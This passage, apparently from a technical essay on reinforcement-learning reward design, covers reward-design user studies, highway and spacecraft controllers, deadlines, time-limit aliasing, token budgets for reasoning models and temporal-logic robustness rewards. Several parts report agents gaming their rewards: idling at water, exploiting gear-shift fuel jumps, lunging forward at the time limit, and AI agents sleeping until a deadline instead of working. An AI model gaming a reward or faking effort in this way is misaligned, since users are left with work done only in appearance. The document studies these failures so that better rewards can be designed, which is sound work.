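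Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. One participant tried a reward function that scored about 138,000 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored about 1,000.

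This definition of overfitting is loose because it doesn't require the submitted reward to have worked better with the participant's own algorithm. It therefore also counts people who picked the wrong reward after a few noisy runs. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged each reward's score over the three algorithms, they counted 11 cases of overfitting among 24 participants (46%).

### Judging steps one at a time

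The main cause of the faulty rewards was that participants scored each state by how good it seemed, which is a natural way to think about rewards. Twenty-five participants (83%) did this. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This is a reasonable ranking of states, but using it as a reward teaches the agent to stand at the water and drink forever.

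In the hardest layout of a 4-by-4 grid, the food is nine steps from the water. On the way to the food, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. If it arrives without getting thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps on average, which earns another 10. It then walks back hungry and thirsty and loses about 9. The whole trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas standing at the water for that long earns about 8.4.

The participant probably meant the 0.3 as credit for completing half the task, but the agent receives it on every step, a fault similar to the one in the bicycle agent's bonus. Potential-based shaping would give the credit when the agent drinks and take it away when it becomes thirsty again.

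Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Knowing this did not always help. One participant explained that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because it would stay at the water to collect the reward instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. In the opposite-corner layout, the optimal policy for this function was to stay in that state.

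The study covers a single small task, and its participants were mostly students working on an unfamiliar problem for an hour. Only four of the first 12 participants, who had a larger grid, submitted a fully correct reward, compared with ten of the other 18. Engineers with weeks to work would presumably catch some of these mistakes, but they would also have to choose more than four numbers, often without a task metric to check them against.

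Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This in effect keeps the base reward separate from the shaping, and would let a team change the algorithm without losing track of the task.

### How many attempts does it take?

Few papers measure how much effort reward design takes. They usually present the finished reward function and rarely record how many versions came before it or how many hours the work took.

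Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) give one of the few counts of this trial and error in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated vehicle that has to land between two flags. The reward terms were already fixed. Participants watched 15 pairs of recorded landings, with an expert's verdict on which was better, and saw the return their current weights gave each landing. They could try new weights quickly because this feedback didn't require training an agent. Participants without further help made 50 adjustments on average.

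Six of the participants also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau that measures how well a reward function agrees with the expert. It equals 1 if the reward function ranks every pair as the expert does. This group made 44 adjustments on average and reported 30% less mental workload. Agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other group.

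The average of 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. So it seems that four of the five qualified practitioners still had a reward that didn't work after dozens of adjustments. With such small groups, though, one or two different participants could have changed the comparison considerably.

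Muslimani and colleagues (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners were 41% more successful at picking one that produced a good policy when they had access to the score. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping does not affect the score when runs never end and all start the same way. The score compares the returns of whole runs, so it should be good at catching mistakes like the reward for standing at the water. It can't show whether a particular algorithm will learn from the reward, so it replaces only some of the trial and error.

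Neither study measured the effort of designing a reward for a real machine. The best available evidence of that effort is indirect and comes from inferring what the designers of a published reward must have known.

### A reward for smoothing traffic

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers for a test with 100 automated vehicles on a highway near Nashville. In dense traffic, small changes in speed can grow into waves that make cars stop and start for no apparent reason, which wastes fuel. A car that keeps a larger gap and brakes less can dampen the waves for all the cars behind it.

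The team wanted to improve the fuel economy of all the vehicles together, but considered a single reward for this at the end of each run too sparse to learn from. They developed one controller that sets the car's acceleration directly and another that works through its adaptive cruise control, and used the second on the road. Both controllers' rewards are sums of penalties weighted by c₁ to c₄.

| Penalty | Controller | What the designer has to know |
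|---|---|---|
| Average fuel use of the car and the human-driven cars behind it | Both | How waves spread through traffic, and how fuel use depends on speed and acceleration |
| Acceleration or braking | Both | What passengers find comfortable, and that uneven driving wastes fuel |
| Gap to the car in front outside set limits | Both | Which gaps are safe and which ones other drivers accept |
| Gap divided by speed | Acceleration only | That the agent may otherwise fall too far behind |
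| Squared difference from a target speed | Cruise control only | Traffic conditions further down the road |

Some of the gap penalties are meant to keep the agent from parking on the highway. Stopping uses the least fuel, so an agent penalised only for fuel use could learn to do that. In the acceleration controller, a gap outside the limits also triggers an override, which brakes if the gap is too small and accelerates if it is too large. At 30 m/s behind a car going equally fast, the limits are 30 m and 180 m. The team penalised the agent whenever the override took control, to discourage the agent from relying on it.

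Designing the fuel penalty required knowledge of both engines and learning algorithms. An accurate model of a particular car has jumps in fuel use where the gears shift. An agent could exploit these by driving unsteadily in a way that saves fuel only for that car. The team therefore used a smoother model that averages over many similar vehicles, in which steady driving uses the least fuel. A vehicle engineer might well have supplied the accurate model without suspecting that it would be worse for training.

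In a simulation of free-flowing traffic, a controller meant for low speeds reduced fuel use per mile by 25% but also reduced average speed by 28%. To address this trade-off, the system on the road combined that controller with a separate one for high speeds, which left both fuel use and speed almost unchanged in free-flowing traffic.

*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) chose its reward weights by engineering insight and tuning in simulation, after scaling the speed term to about the same size as the other terms. The weight is 10,000 for a collision and 5 for speed, and the reward also includes terms for following distance, comfort and energy. One collision counts as much as 2,000 steps at one scaled unit below the nominal speed. If another team halved the time step without adjusting the weights, the vehicle would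 collect twice as many speed rewards per minute, but the collision penalty would still be 10,000. The weights are therefore hard to reuse without knowing how the original team chose them.

### Changing a reward to make a proof possible

Sometimes the reward also has to suit the method engineers use to check the finished controller. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to steer one simulated spacecraft towards another and dock with it. They wanted to prove that the approaching spacecraft would always arrive. Their verification software searches a whole region of states for one that violates a given property. If it finds none, the property holds throughout the region.

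The software they used handles formulas made of straight-line pieces, which excludes the ordinary distance √(x² + y²). Mandal and colleagues first tried polar coordinates, in which distance is a single variable. They managed to train a controller this way, but the equations of motion became too complicated to verify. They then switched to the Manhattan distance, d = |x| + |y|, and changed the reward to match. The new reward for approaching the target is the change from one step to the next in

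2 × 2^(−d/5) + 2 × 2^(−d/0.5)

where d is in metres. This is potential-based shaping without the discount factor. Moving from 5 m away to the target earns about 3 points in total, more than a third of them in the last half metre, so the agent has a strong incentive to finish the approach.

The original controller failed verification in many regions. From one starting point, it moved steadily away from the target and turned around only after many steps. An engineer checking only whether the spacecraft eventually docked might have accepted this detour, but it made the controller much harder to verify. The new controller flew almost directly to the target from the same point.

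Besides changing the reward, Mandal and colleagues reduced each of the network's two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced its activation functions with ones the software handles better. They also stopped showing the agent its overall speed and the speed limit, and started training runs within 5 m of the target instead of 150 m. They say the new reward strongly encourages direct approaches, but because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

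The software then proved that if the spacecraft starts within 25 m of the target along each axis, with a speed of up to 0.2 m/s along each axis, either its distance or its speed will be lower than at the start within 12 steps. Both are measured with the Manhattan norm, which adds up the absolute values along each axis. Since the speed cannot keep falling forever, the spacecraft must eventually move closer. The proof covered 71 regions and took about 3.8 hours of computation.

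This is weaker than proving that the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues would also have to show that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it starts approaching, which they left for future work. They report more complete guarantees from a different method, which trains a second neural network alongside the controller to certify that the spacecraft reaches the target and stays within the speed limit.

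## Why does "stop within five seconds" not fit an ordinary reward?

The five-second deadline is hard to express in an ordinary reward, even for a designer who knows the vehicle and the learning algorithm well. Such a reward depends on the vehicle's distance to the line, its speed and its braking, none of which shows how long ago the signal appeared. The designer can penalise slowness or discount later rewards, but neither marks the moment when a stop becomes too late.

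### Deadlines, windows and moving bounds

Timed requirements come in at least three forms:

| Requirement | Example | How the vehicle can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline counted from an event | Stop within 5 seconds of the signal | It is still moving after 5 seconds |
| A window with a start and an end | Pull away again between 10 and 15 seconds after the signal | It leaves too early or too late |
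| A bound that changes over time | For the first 5 seconds, go no faster than 12 − 2t m/s, where t is the time since the signal | It exceeds the falling limit at any moment |

In each case, whether a state is acceptable depends on the time since the signal. Under the falling speed limit, the vehicle may travel at 5 m/s three seconds after the signal, when the limit is 6 m/s, but not four seconds after it, when the limit is 4 m/s. The time since the run began is not enough to judge a state either, unless the signal always appears at the same moment.

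### The same state at different times

Suppose the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² from the start. After 4 seconds it is 6 m from the line and travelling at 2 m/s, and one more second of the same braking brings it to rest exactly on the deadline. If it instead brakes at 5 m/s² until it reaches 2 m/s and then holds that speed, it gets to the same point at the same speed about 9 seconds after the signal, too late to meet the deadline whatever it does next.

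A Markov reward must be the same for the last second of both runs, because the states and actions are the same. If coming to rest earns 1 point in the punctual run, it also earns 1 point in the late one. Discounting reduces the late reward, but not to zero. With γ = 0.99 per step of 0.1 seconds, the punctual stop is worth 0.61 and the late one 0.38. Missing the deadline by a single step lowers the return by only 1%.

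The policy has the same problem as the reward. Suppose a slippery patch delays the vehicle, and it is still moving at 2 m/s with half a second left. It now has to brake at 4 m/s² instead of 2. A policy based only on distance and speed must either brake at 4 m/s² whenever the vehicle reaches this distance and speed, or miss the deadline whenever the vehicle is running late.

The requirement to "stop within five seconds" is an example of the limits on Markov rewards described earlier. The workaround of penalising everything except braking at 2 m/s² fails if a slippery patch delays the vehicle.

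### Can a penalty for slowness replace the deadline?

Designers often subtract a little reward for every step a task takes, as in the roundabout and intersection controllers discussed earlier. Comparing two policies shows how well this penalty substitutes for a deadline. Policy X always stops the vehicle after 6 seconds, so it never meets the five-second deadline. Policy Y meets the deadline in 80% of runs, stopping after 4 seconds, but takes 16 seconds in the rest. Neither policy crosses the line.

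| Score | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that meet the deadline | 0 | 0.8 | Y |
| −1 for each second until the stop | −6 | −6.4 | X |
| 1 for stopping, with γ = 0.99 per second | 0.941 | 0.939 | X |
| 1 for stopping, with γ = 0.9 per second | 0.531 | 0.562 | Y |

The penalty per second measures the average stopping time, so Y's rare but very long delays outweigh its many punctual stops. With the discounted bonus, the two policies tie when γ is about 0.963 per second. Y scores higher below that value, and X scores higher above it. The break-even value depends only on the stopping times of X and Y, so it would be the same if the deadline were 3 seconds or 10.

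The ranking also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, X ranks first if steps last one second, but Y ranks first if they last 0.1 seconds, because the discount factor is then about 0.904 per second.

Choosing a lower γ does not solve the problem in general. Compare a policy that always stops after exactly 5 seconds with one that stops after 2 seconds in half its runs and after 7 seconds in the other half. Only the steady policy always meets the deadline. But the erratic one has the lower average, 4.5 seconds, so a penalty per second ranks it higher. So does a discounted bonus, whatever the discount factor, because

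(γ² + γ⁷)/2 ≥ γ^4.5 > γ⁵

for every γ between 0 and 1. A larger penalty or bonus multiplies both scores by the same amount, and a potential shifts both equally, so neither can correct the order.

### When the fastest stop is good enough

An ordinary reward is enough when one policy is the fastest in every situation. If the agent is rewarded for stopping as soon as possible, it will learn that policy and meet any deadline that can be met. The vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 2 seconds, and neither the reward nor the agent has to track elapsed time. For an emergency stop, this may be what the designer wants.

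This approach makes the vehicle brake two and a half times as hard as the 5-second deadline requires. It also fails if the requirement is a time window, because the vehicle can then stop too early. When chance affects the stopping time, the policy that is fastest on average may not be on time most often, as X and Y show.

An obvious compromise is to penalise both time and hard braking. Suppose the reward subtracts w points for every second the vehicle is moving, plus a² points per second for braking at rate a. Stopping from speed v takes v/a seconds, so the total cost is

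(v/a)(w + a²) = v(w/a + a)

which is lowest when a = √w. If the designer sets w = 4, the vehicle learns to brake at 2 m/s² and stops from 10 m/s in exactly 5 seconds, which looks like a success. But it brakes at 2 m/s² from every other speed as well. From 15 m/s it takes 7.5 seconds and misses the deadline, even if the line is far enough away. From 5 m/s it stops in 2.5 seconds, although braking half as hard would do.

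The weight therefore controls how hard the vehicle brakes, and affects when it stops only indirectly. For the vehicle to take the full 5 seconds to stop from any speed, w would have to equal (v/5)², where v is the speed when the signal appeared. Once the vehicle starts braking, its current state no longer includes that speed.

### Ending the run at the deadline

Another remedy is to end every training run after 5 seconds and give 1 point for stopping before then. With γ = 1, X now scores 0 and Y scores 0.8, so the return equals the share of runs that meet the deadline. The reward function doesn't have to track time, because the simulator does.

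The agent, however, cannot see the simulator's clock, so to it, a run that reaches 2 m/s at 6 m from the line sometimes continues and sometimes ends for no apparent reason. It learns an average value for the two situations, which is wrong for both. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this state aliasing, because states that differ only in the remaining time look identical. They add that the apparent chance of a sudden ending depends on the agent's own behaviour. An agent that stays in one state for a whole run of T steps sees the run end there once in T steps, while an agent that always leaves that state at once never sees a run end there. The average therefore shifts as the policy changes, which can make training unstable.

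Their remedy is to add the remaining time to what the agent observes. Their simplest example has two states. The agent can wait in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for 1 point, but after jumping it loses 1 point on every further step and can't go back. The best plan is to jump on the last step, which an agent can learn if it sees the remaining time. Without that information, the best fixed choice is never to jump.

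A second example is closer to the stopping vehicle. A car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns 1 point if it reaches the exit in time. On each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one place 50% of the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time.

Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%, so it should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking straight away. The right action in the same place therefore depends on the time left. In the experiment, an agent trained with PPO learned to adapt to the remaining time when it could observe it. Without that information, agents learned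 worse strategies that varied between training runs.

Hiding the time from an agent can make it learn a worse policy, even when the best policy doesn't depend on the time. Pardo and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, and gave it three steps, with a penalty of 1 point per move. The agent should have stayed put if the nearest goal was too far away to reach, but Q-learning without the time always headed for the nearest goal.

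Q-learning should ignore the estimates for neighbouring cells on the last step of a run, but it cannot identify which step is last. In this experiment, it counted the neighbour's value two-thirds of the time. The paper's formula gives a value of 49 to a cell next to the 50-point goal, about 31 to the next cell, then 20, then 12. That last cell has a positive value even though it is four moves from the goal and the agent has only three steps. Algorithms that learn only from the complete returns of finished runs avoid this mistake, but they still can't learn when to jump in the two-state example.

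### How much does a visible clock help?

Pardo and colleagues also trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, most limited to 1,000 steps, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often did equally well at first. The version without the time then stopped improving on several tasks, probably because better agents survive until the time limit more often and so are affected more by a limit they can't observe. With γ = 1, the performance of the version without the time often collapsed.

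An agent that can see the time will sometimes use it in ways the designer did not intend. On a task where a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This is the right behavior if the task really ends there, but if the robot is supposed to keep hopping, it will fall over.

The designer must therefore decide whether a time limit is part of the task or only a convenience for training. If it is a convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend hiding the time from the agent and crediting it at the cut-off with the estimated value of carrying on. An agent trained this way on runs of only 200 steps later hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A deadline is part of the task, so the agent should see how much time is left and get no credit for value after the cut-off.

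Many agents that cannot observe the time still perform well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several explanations: the time limit may be so long that it rarely matters, the discount factor may be low, or something else in the observations may reveal the time. The last explanation could easily apply to the stopping vehicle. If every training run starts 30 m from the line at 10 m/s, the agent can estimate the elapsed time well from distance and speed together. The designer might notice the problem only when the vehicle starts from a different speed or hits a slippery patch.

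An agent that sees its deadlines can still miss them if thinking took no time during training. In a toy experiment in *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents had to choose one of five ways to think about a problem before answering. The slower ways were more accurate. Every agent saw how urgent and how difficult the problem was, but for half of them thinking took no time during training. In the test, where thinking did take time, these agents chose the slowest method 94% of the time and missed 79% of their deadlines. Agents trained with realistic delays missed none, and succeeded on 47% of problems, compared with 16% for those trained without delays.

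### Language models negotiating against a clock

Language models can read a deadline in their instructions, which might make a special reward or a clock unnecessary. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this without training any models. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, including the salary, bonus and start date, and had to agree within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The experiment counted the time for each message at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute. One condition gave the models the total time at the start, and the other also gave them the remaining seconds with every message.

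With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, then the model behind ChatGPT, the visible countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. Offers were about equally generous with and without the countdown, but the odds that the other side would accept one were six times higher with it. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so it could evidently negotiate and keep to a limit that was easy to count.

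The models had the speaking rate, so they could have roughly estimated the elapsed time from the length of the conversation. In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues told them to estimate it before every message. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Deadline stated once | Told to track the time | Visible countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 56 | 70 |
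| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 14 | 35 |

Tracking the time helped two of the models but not the third. Urging GPT-5.1-chat-latest to hurry, without giving the time, produced more deals than the countdown. So part of the problem was that the model didn't act on the deadline even when told how much time was left. The countdown's effect also varied between models. It was statistically significant in only five of ten comparisons, and some models reached almost no deals in either condition. There were no human negotiators for comparison.

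Newer models control their time better, but some do so much better than others. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. All the agents could check a clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, its older GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in only 4%. When the requested time for a task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, while Fable, which mostly worked for as long as the task needed, worked about twice as long.

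Agents that finished on time did not always work the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 such Astra runs on practical tasks. In 11 of them the agent was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. A reward for finishing at the right moment would have given those 14 runs full marks, so if the user wants the agent to keep working, the reward must also depend on that.

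### Rewards for keeping to a length budget

The largest body of evidence on training with such limits comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers usually set the limit in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. This case is easier than the stopping vehicle because the model's state is all the text so far, so answers of different lengths are never in the same state. The designer can also score the whole answer once at the end.

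Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem and used the reward

1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. Its length reward falls slowly when an answer is too short but reaches zero when it is 25% too long. Li and colleagues used a stricter rule, with a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and within the budget. The table compares the three rules for a budget of 2,000 tokens, assuming the format is right.

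| Reward | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 2,500 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing the target length | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Small extra reward for length | 1 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, a correct answer that exceeds the budget still earns far more than a wrong one that stays within it. Only the all-or-nothing rule makes length a requirement rather than a preference.

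All three approaches worked to some extent. On mathematics problems, the average length of answers from Aggarwal and Welleck's model was within about 3% of the target, but answers that were too long offset those that were too short. The root-mean-square error, in which these differences don't cancel out, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On other kinds of problem, the average length was off by 21% to 41%.

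Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn from a strict rule despite its sparse reward. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that only had to stay below a maximum length, but they argue that its penalty had to increase gradually for training to work. Before training, Li and colleagues' model never gave a correct answer within 1,000 tokens. Afterwards it did so 73% of the time, compared with 28% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The training mixed limits from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the untrained model already succeeded 23% of the time at 8,000, so the looser limits probably provided the early successes that a sparse reward needs. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Li and colleagues' model answered 77% of problems correctly, counting answers that ran over, slightly below the 79% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

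Showing the model its progress helps here too. Wen and colleagues found that stating the budget once was not enough, so they inserted a marker each time the model had used another eighth of it. Accuracy was higher with the markers. They also lowered the budget in stages during training. When given 2,000 tokens, a model trained only on a budget of 6,000 finished in time on 47% of problems, while a model whose training budget had been lowered to 2,000 in stages finished in time on 87%.

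Tokens are a poor measure of time when a model has to wait for other software. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model with time limits in seconds and let it check a clock. A late answer earned nothing, even if it was correct. When the limit was three-quarters of the time the model normally took, the share of answers that arrived on time rose from 30% to 53% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 48% to 56% on an easier set. Not all of the gain came from the reward, because training the model to imitate well-timed answers before reinforcement learning had already raised the shares to 47% and 56%. The reward also includes a bonus that grows as a correct answer gets closer to the deadline. The bonus was meant to make the model use all the available time, but it could also encourage a model to finish early and wait, as some of the agents in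 *AgentTime* did.

Developers also have to decide how to treat answers that hit the length limit during training. Penalising them can punish sound reasoning just for being long, as *DAPO* (2025) points out. A common alternative is to exclude them from training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that excluding them helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but penalising them worked better at 32,000, where fewer sound answers were cut off.

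But if the limit is a real requirement, leaving runs that miss the deadline out of training removes that requirement from the reward. Policy Y would then look perfect, and so would a policy that was on time in only one run out of 100. *EasyPPO* (2026) describes this in practice. When training left out cut-off answers, the reward for completed answers rose while the share of answers that were cut off approached 100%.

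For Anthropic's current models, the countdown a model sees is separate from the enforced limit. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer can give a model a token budget for a whole task, and the model sees a running count of what remains. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A developer who needs a firm limit has to set a separate cap on the output of each request.

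## Can a score for timed requirements serve as the reward?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over stated time intervals. A computer can calculate a robustness score for a recorded run, which measures by how much the run meets or fails an STL formula. If this score could serve as the reward, a designer could write the five-second deadline as a formula instead of hand-tuning penalties. Researchers have trained agents this way since at least 2015, with some success. But the score is calculated for a whole run, and turning it into a reward for each step brings back several problems designers hoped to avoid.

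### Writing the stopping requirement as a formula

The smallest STL formula is a comparison, such as v ≤ 0.1, where v is the vehicle's speed in m/s. Designers combine comparisons with "and" (written ∧), "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and add operators for time:

- G[a,b] φ, read "always", means that φ holds at every moment between a and b.
- F[a,b] φ, read "eventually", means that φ holds at some moment between a and b.

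Suppose a speed of 0.1 m/s counts as standing still. Let x be the distance left to the line in metres and u the braking in m/s², with 3 m/s² as the limit of comfort. The stopping requirement is then

F[0,5](v ≤ 0.1) ∧ G[0,5](x ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,5](u ≤ 3)

The formulas for the other kinds of timed requirement are just as short. "Pull away between 10 and 15 seconds after the signal, and not before" becomes G[5,10](v ≤ 0.1) ∧ F[10,15](v ≥ 1). If the recording includes a timer t, the falling speed limit becomes G[0,5](v + 2t ≤ 12).

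Operators can also be nested. The formula G[0,60](signal → F[0,5](v ≤ 0.1)) means that whenever the signal appears during the first minute, the vehicle must stop within 5 seconds.

A formula requires only what is written in it. Under F[0,5](v ≤ 0.1), the vehicle may slow to 0.1 m/s within 5 seconds and then immediately speed up again. If it has to remain stopped for 10 seconds, the designer must write F[0,5] G[0,10](v ≤ 0.1).

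### Scoring a run

The score of a formula comes from the scores of its parts, as Hamilton (2022) explains in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| v ≤ 0.1, at one moment | 0.1 − v |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ, from a to b | the smallest score of φ in that window |
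| eventually φ, from a to b | the largest score of φ in that window |

A positive score means the run meets the formula, and a negative score means it fails. For the deadline, the score is 0.1 minus the lowest speed the vehicle reaches within 5 seconds. Braking at 1.5 m/s² leaves it at 2.5 m/s, which scores −2.4. The next table gives the scores for all three requirements.

| Constant braking | Deadline | Line | Comfort | Whole formula |
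|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | −2.4 | −1.25 | 1.5 | −2.4 |
| 1.8 m/s² | −0.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| 2 m/s² | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 | 20 | −2 | −2 |

Only braking at 2 m/s² satisfies the whole formula. The speed can't fall below zero, so the deadline score can't exceed 0.1, and stopping in 2 seconds scores no higher than stopping in 5. This is an advantage over a penalty for slowness, which is always smallest for the fastest stop.

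The score measures how far the speed is from its threshold, not how early or late the vehicle stops. Braking at 2.5 m/s² stops the vehicle one second early, but its deadline score is still 0.1. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore also uses a score for tolerance to delay, which counts how many steps late a run could be and still meet the formula. This score is 10 for braking at 2.5 m/s² and 0 for braking at 2 m/s².

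### Paying the score once per run

The most faithful reward is the robustness score itself, given at the end of the run. With γ = 1, the return then equals the score.

A simpler reward is 1 for meeting the formula and 0 for failing it. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared this reward with the robustness score, using a simulated robot on a grid. On an easy task, both agents always succeeded. On a harder one, the robot had to enter a blue region and a green region every 4 time units. After 1,200 training runs, the agent with the all-or-nothing reward never succeeded in tests, while the agent with the robustness score always did. The all-or-nothing reward gave no credit for near misses, so that agent was searching at random until it happened to succeed.

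Jones and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the highest average score is the one most likely to meet the formula. This isn't true in general. Suppose one policy meets the stopping deadline in 90% of runs and is still travelling at 5 m/s in the rest. Its average deadline score is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 4.9 = −0.4. A policy that always slows to 0.2 m/s has a higher average, −0.1, even though it never meets the deadline the formula requires. An engineer might well prefer the second policy, since 0.2 m/s is nearly a standstill.

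*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) tested the approach on a real robot that had to put bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster's body, reach the slot, keep its gripper closed until then, and open it afterwards. After 800 training attempts, the robot succeeded in all 10 tests. With a hand-designed reward that had three weights, it never learned when to release the bread.

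In simulation, a carefully tuned hand-designed reward did about as well as the robustness score when an arm had to reach one goal, but much worse when the arm had to visit three goals in order. Li and colleagues judged these simulated policies by the same score, which somewhat favours the agents trained on it, but the toaster result doesn't have this problem.

None of these tasks had a deadline. Li and colleagues made time limits optional in truncated linear temporal logic, their version of the language. They argue that someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge seldom knows how long each movement should take, and a badly chosen limit could make the task impossible. Their policies also had separate parameters for every time step, so they could act differently in the same position at different times, which an ordinary policy based on the current state can't do.

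### Paying the score at every step

Hamilton built a tool called STLGym that replaces the reward of an existing simulator with a robustness score. The user lists the quantities to record and writes the formulas, and the learning algorithm stays the same. STLGym can give the score once at the end of the run, or give the score of the run so far after every step.

In one experiment, agents had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it within 0.5 radians (29°) of vertical. Hamilton trained ten agents with each of three rewards. Agents given the score at every step learned faster than those given the simulator's usual hand-written reward, even when judged by that reward. Agents given the score only at the end did not learn a good policy. Hamilton recommends training on the score at every step but judging the result by the score of the whole run, because the sign of that score shows whether the policy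 meets the requirement.

But adding up the score of the run so far at each step is different from scoring the whole run once. The table compares the two for the stopping deadline alone, over 50 steps with γ = 1.

| Run | Score of the run | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² until it stops | 0.1 | −240 |
| Brake at 5 m/s² until it stops | 0.1 | −90 |
| Brake at 5 m/s² down to 0.5 m/s, then keep rolling | −0.4 | −105.5 |

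The last vehicle never stops, but it collects more reward than the one that stops gently and on time. While the vehicle is slowing down, the score so far is 0.1 minus its current speed. Summing these scores therefore gives almost the same reward as the simple speed penalty discussed at the start, under which the vehicle learns to brake as hard as it can. Adding the comfort limit to the formula lowers the total for the harsh stop to −158.5, which is still better than −240.

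This pressure to hurry does no harm for the pendulum, because the designer wants it upright as early as possible. It is a problem when the requirement is to finish by a deadline without rushing more than necessary.

STLGym may be more useful for correcting an agent that can already do most of its task. Hamilton trained agents to balance a pole on a cart for 200 steps, but some dropped the pole soon after that. He then retrained them with formulas that required the cart to stay near the middle of the track and the pole to stay within 5° of upright. In the example runs he shows, the retrained agents were still balancing the pole after 500 steps.

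### The worst requirement hides the others

Because "and" takes the smallest score, only the requirement with the lowest score counts. When the vehicle brakes at 1.8 m/s², its score is −0.9 because it is late. Stopping a metre further from the line or braking more smoothly would leave the score at −0.9.

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, regard using the minimum as a fault because the agent gets no credit for improving anything but the worst item, a problem known as shadowing. Li and colleagues see it as a strength because the minimum directs the agent to whatever is currently holding it back, and the designer doesn't have to find the right weights.

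But which requirement is worst depends on the units. In the table of braking rates, the late stop at 1.8 m/s² scores −0.9 and the harsh stop at 5 m/s² scores −2, so the late stop ranks higher. If the designer writes the same speed limit in km/h, the late vehicle is 3.24 km/h too fast and scores −3.24. The harsh stop still scores −2 and now ranks higher. Both runs violate the formula in either unit, but the change reverses which one earns the agent more reward.

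Designers therefore have to rescale the parts of a formula, which amounts to choosing weights. Li and colleagues did this by hand for their toaster robot, whose gripper position ran from 0 to 100 while its other measurements were on a different scale.

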